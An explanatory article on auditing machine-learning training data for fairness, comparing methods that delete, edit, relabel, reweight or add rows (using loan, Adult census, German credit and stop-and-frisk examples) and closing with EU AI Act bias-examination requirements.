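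Gopher's top rule for the same data describes young Black people stopped outdoors who fitted no relevant description. Pradhan and colleagues note that the police department's practice of stopping and frisking Black and Latino people more often was unconstitutional. These rows may accurately record what the officers did, in which case checking them for clerical errors would find nothing to correct. The label records whether an officer chose to frisk someone, so a classifier that predicts it well will repeat the officers' choices. It may be better to predict something else, such as whether the person was carrying a weapon.

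### Who gains when the gap narrows

When a gap shrinks because the better-off group does worse, fairness researchers call it levelling down. In the loan example, the protected group gained eight approvals and the comparison group lost six, so a third of the reduction came from refusing people in the comparison group. The lender could have reached the same gap in other ways:

| Change in approvals, protected group (160) | Change in approvals, comparison group (240) | New approval rates | New gap | Contribution |
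|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | 0 | 0.475 and 0.600 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| +8 | −6 | 0.450 and 0.575 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0 | −18 | 0.400 and 0.525 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If the deletion changed nothing for the protected group and led to 18 fewer approvals in the comparison group, it would help no loan applicant, yet the subgroup's contribution would be as large as in the other cases. Pradhan et al. and Surve and Pradhan list only the percentage by which the gap fell, so their tables don't show how much of the improvement came from levelling down.

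The retrained classifier's approval gap is 0.125 whether or not the changed decisions are correct, but its accuracy depends on which applicants are labelled creditworthy. Of the 30 decisions that changed, 16 were new approvals and 14 were new refusals. The original classifier is right about 332 applicants (83%). If all the new approvals went to creditworthy people and all the new refusals to people who weren't, the retrained classifier would be right about 362 (90.5%). If it were the other way round, it would be right about only 302 (75.5%).

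Extra approvals don't always help the protected group, because an applicant whom the lender approves by mistake may end up in debt. Refusing someone who would have defaulted may do them no harm.

### What deletion costs in accuracy

Deleting FUME's leading subgroups lowered accuracy by at most about 4%. For the lender, a drop of four percentage points would mean 16 more wrong decisions out of 400. That seems a small loss for halving a gap, though accuracy could fall much more for one group than it does on average.

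Surve and Pradhan's baseline, which deletes the protected group's unfavourable cases, reduced accuracy far more, by close to 15% on Adult. This is probably because the only women left in the training data have high incomes. The forest then learns that being a woman perfectly predicts a high income, although this is false for 89% of the women.

About 75% of the people in the census data have the low-income label, so a program that predicted "low income" for everybody would be right about 75% of the time. In *AIM* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a neural network trained on the same data was right about 84% of the time. A forest that started near 84% and lost 15% would do worse than the program that always predicts "low income".

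Measured accuracy shows how much a remedy harms the classifier only if the held-out labels are right. In the Adult data, the held-out labels contain household incomes, as the training labels do. A classifier that stopped crediting married men with their wives' earnings would disagree with those labels more often, so its measured accuracy would fall even though its predictions had improved. An auditor who suspects the labels should check a sample of held-out cases by hand before rejecting a remedy because it lowers accuracy.

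### Editing the rows

The lender can change a subgroup instead of deleting it. Gopher applies the same edit to every row in the subgroup, such as adding eight hours to each person's working week, and searches for the edit that reduces the disparity most. It improves the edit step by step and replaces any value that can't occur in the data with the nearest possible one.

Pradhan and colleagues compared these edits with deletion. The Adult rules in the table differ from the neural network's rules, probably because their default model was logistic regression.

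| Data | Rows | Edit | Fall in gap after deletion | Fall in gap after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Women aged 45 or over | Men under 45 | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| German credit | Men aged 45 or over who paid back all credits duly | Men under 45 who have paid existing credits duly | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| Adult | Divorced, separated or widowed, aged 45 or over | Married | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Adult | Women who never married | Sex and marital status changed to the favoured values | 19.1% | 0.6% |
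| Stop-and-frisk | Black, under 25, outside, fits no relevant description | White, fits a relevant description | 25.6% | 14.3% |
| Stop-and-frisk | White, casing a victim, no violent crime, not near the scene | Near the scene but not casing a victim | 8.2% | 13.7% |

Three of the nine reported edits reduced the gap by more than deletion did. Editing also keeps the number of rows the same, which matters for a table as small as the German one.

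But none of these edits corrects a mistake, because the recorded sex and age of the German women aged 45 or over were already right. Most of the rows behind the top German rules have the label "good risk", so turning them into young men gives the classifier invented evidence that young men repay. The gap shrinks because the table now contains people who don't exist. A lender that did this could hardly defend its records to a regulator.

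The edits are more useful for diagnosis. For the divorced, separated and widowed people in the Adult data, changing marital status alone had as much effect as deleting them. This suggests that their effect comes from the link the classifier makes between marriage and income, which fits what is known about household incomes. An auditor unaware of this problem with the data could take the result as a reason to ask how the census recorded married people's incomes.

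### Changing labels, groups or features one at a time

Yao and Liu make this kind of diagnosis more systematic. They estimate the influence of changing a row's label, group or features, as well as of removing the row. They then swap the rows with the largest estimated effects for their altered versions and retrain, repeating each training run ten times.

All three of Yao and Liu's fairness measures improved on the data they tried, which included COMPAS, Adult, celebrity photographs and an artificial dataset. Changing labels worked very well on the real data but not on the artificial data, which was designed to have clean labels. When they added errors to the artificial labels, changing labels became more effective there. So if relabelling a subgroup reduces the lender's gap much more than any other change, that is some reason to check the labels first.

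A large effect from changing labels is, on its own, a weak reason to think the labels are wrong. On COMPAS, changing labels had larger estimated effects than the other changes. Yao and Liu attribute this to the method, because switching a label alters the row directly, whereas a generative network makes gentler and more realistic changes to the features. An auditor should therefore expect relabelling to have large effects even when every label is right.

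Changing a person's group has a subtler weakness, because the original classifier supplies the label for the altered row. If that classifier is biased in favour of men, the label for a woman's row changed to a man's will have the same bias. The comparison would be more convincing if the label came from a model the auditor had reason to trust.

The strongest evidence comes from tests in which researchers planted the faults themselves and so knew which rows were wrong. Yao and Liu flipped labels in the Adult data at rates that depended on the person's group. The rows with the highest scores for relabelling contained far more of the flipped labels than a random sample did, and correcting them made the model fairer. In another test, they roughly tripled the number of high-income men, and almost all the rows with the highest scores for changing group belonged to men. Replacing those rows with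 invented rows for women narrowed the gap.

The poisoned rows were also known in Gopher's test, and the outlier detector missed them because the attack had placed them close to genuine rows. Deleting the two most influential clusters would leave about 30% of the poisoned rows in the data and remove any genuine rows in those clusters. An investigator could use the clusters to decide where to look, but would still have to examine the rows.

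### Flipping labels to explain one refusal

An applicant may care more about her own refusal than about the gap. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* looks for the fewest training labels, up to a limit, that must be flipped for a retrained network to change its decision about her.

Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels out of 10,000. The method ranks the labels in two ways and combines the rankings:

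- It fits a linear regression to the training data. A regression's prediction for the applicant is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the labels with the largest weights are the ones that matter most to her.
- It compares which units in the network are active for the applicant and for each training row, because the network tends to treat inputs with similar patterns in similar ways.

The method then flips the highest-ranked labels one at a time, retraining after each flip, until the applicant's prediction changes or it reaches the limit. In tests on more than 1,100 people from seven datasets, it needed to change only a small share of the labels when it succeeded. It succeeded for some people far from the decision boundary as well as some near it. The auditor can restrict the search to labels that could be biased, such as unfavourable labels of people in the applicant's own group.

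A successful search would show the lender that the refusal depends on, say, four past borrowers' records, but not that any of the four labels is wrong. The network might also have changed its decision with the original labels and a different random seed, so the lender would need to retrain it several times without flipping any labels. If the prediction changes in half of those runs, the four labels explain very little of the refusal.

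### Deleting rows that look discriminatory

Gopher and FUME choose rows by their effect on the gap, while Liu and colleagues choose them by checking whether similar people in the other group got a different label. Suppose the lender's table contains a woman labeled "bad risk" and four men with almost the same features, three of whom are labeled "good risk". If the four comparisons count equally, her row has a bias score of 0.75.

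The men compared with a woman don't always count equally. A man counts for more if he is very similar to her and if most men like him have the same label as he does. The second condition reduces the influence of flukes, such as a man with a terrible credit history who happened to repay. Two people are comparable if none of their numerical features differ by more than a set amount and at most a few of their other features differ. The method also links people indirectly, through chains of comparable people.

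To test the scores, Liu and colleagues deleted high-scoring rows from the COMPAS data, retrained the model, and compared the result with deleting the same number of rows at random. Deleting the high-scoring rows clearly reduced all four measures of unfairness, which covered the treatment of individuals as well as groups, while random deletion left the model about as unfair as before.

Random deletion is a lenient control here, though. If favourable labels are more common, the method deletes only rows with favourable labels from the advantaged group. Otherwise, it deletes only rows with unfavourable labels from the disadvantaged group. Either choice changes the balance of labels between the groups, which would narrow a gap even if the scores were uninformative. The stricter control, which matches groups and labels, would show what the scores add.

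The method identified the biased rows with 97.0% to 99.8% accuracy on artificial data in which Liu and colleagues had built the discrimination in, either by setting a different threshold for one group or by flipping 10% of its labels. Both groups had the same distribution of features in these tests, which makes it easy to find a good match for everyone.

Real data are harder to interpret. In one example from the Adult data, a married man of 34 has a high-income label and a score of 0.71. The row that contributes most to his score belongs to a divorced woman of 35 with the same education and type of job but a low-income label. The method treats this as a sign that he had an unfair advantage. But the census gives his household's income and, presumably, only her own, so the difference in labels may come from how the survey recorded incomes.

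In five-fold tests with a neural network on Adult, deletion reduced the gap in equalized odds between men and women from 11.6 to 7.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.4% to 83.7%. The original gap had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across folds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Reweighting and adding rows

Deletion sets a row's weight to zero, but the lender can also lower the weight without removing the row. By the first-order estimate, halving the weights of the 5% subgroup would have about half the effect of deleting it. This may be a sensible compromise if some of the subgroup's files are doubtful and others are sound.

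Reweighting can also skip the search for a subgroup. One standard method, which Liu and colleagues use for comparison, gives each combination of group and label its own weight, chosen so that both groups have the same share of favourable labels. If the lender's training data have the same mix of people as its held-out set, 56% of all borrowers repaid. The weights would then be:

| | Repaid | Did not repay |
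|---|---|---|
| Protected group (50% repaid) | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Comparison group (60% repaid) | 0.93 | 1.10 |

No weight is far from 1, and no borrower is deleted. But the method is meant to remove the whole difference in repayment, including any part that is real.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding synthetic rows. They made each one by blending a low-scoring row with a similar row from the same group, and gave it the low-scoring row's label. On Adult, this reduced the equalized odds gap to 7.6 points and kept accuracy at 84.4%. It required more changes to the data and more computing time than deletion did.

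Collecting real data is often the better way to add rows, but it helps with only some kinds of disparity. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides the difference in error between groups into three parts. Variance is error from having too few training rows, so more rows reduce it. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error from a model that is too simple for the pattern, and a more flexible model can reduce it. Noise is error that remains because the recorded features don't fully determine the outcome, and reducing it requires better features.

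Deleting rows can't add information about anyone, so it is the wrong response to a disparity that comes from variance or noise. Suppose the lender makes more mistakes about self-employed applicants because its table contains only 20 of them. Deleting other borrowers might shrink the gap by making the classifier worse for everyone else, whereas adding records of another 200 self-employed borrowers would improve the decisions. Yao and Liu found that simply removing training rows was not always a good strategy in their artificial dataset of 1,000 rows.

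Adding training examples from the worse-off group doesn't always help that group either. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They used coloured digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments, and averaged the results over nine runs.

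For some subgroups, their share of the training data made no difference to the model's accuracy on them. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its further training included none of them or only them. For other subgroups, the share mattered a lot. The skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any of them. Across the real datasets, the slope of accuracy against share ranged from 0 to 0.14, so increasing a subgroup's share from none to all of the data raised accuracy on it by up to 14 points.

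A larger share did not consistently help the subgroups usually expected to benefit, namely those that were rare in the earlier training data, poorly served by the model, or very unbalanced in their labels. Alloula and colleagues propose that the share matters when the model's internal representations of the subgroups are very different. If the model represents older and younger patients' X-rays similarly, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. They prove a limited version of this, for models in which only the last layer is trained further, and in their experiments the separation between subgroups correlated with sensitivity to their shares.

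These results concern accuracy on images and text, while the lender has a table of borrowers and a gap in approvals, so they may not apply. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a group's small share of the data is the problem. Before paying for new records, the lender could retrain with a random half of the group's existing rows and see whether decisions about the group get worse. If they don't, doubling the rows probably won't make them much better.

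### What the law asks for

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring people's credit, to examine their training data for possible biases and take suitable measures against them. Deleting subgroups and retraining is one way to gather evidence for this, though the Act doesn't prescribe it.

The rules for this class of systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the date, partly because the technical standards were late. Most of those standards are still in development.

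The amendment also helps auditors, who can't measure a racial gap without knowing people's race. The new Article 4a (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*) allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they protect people's rights.
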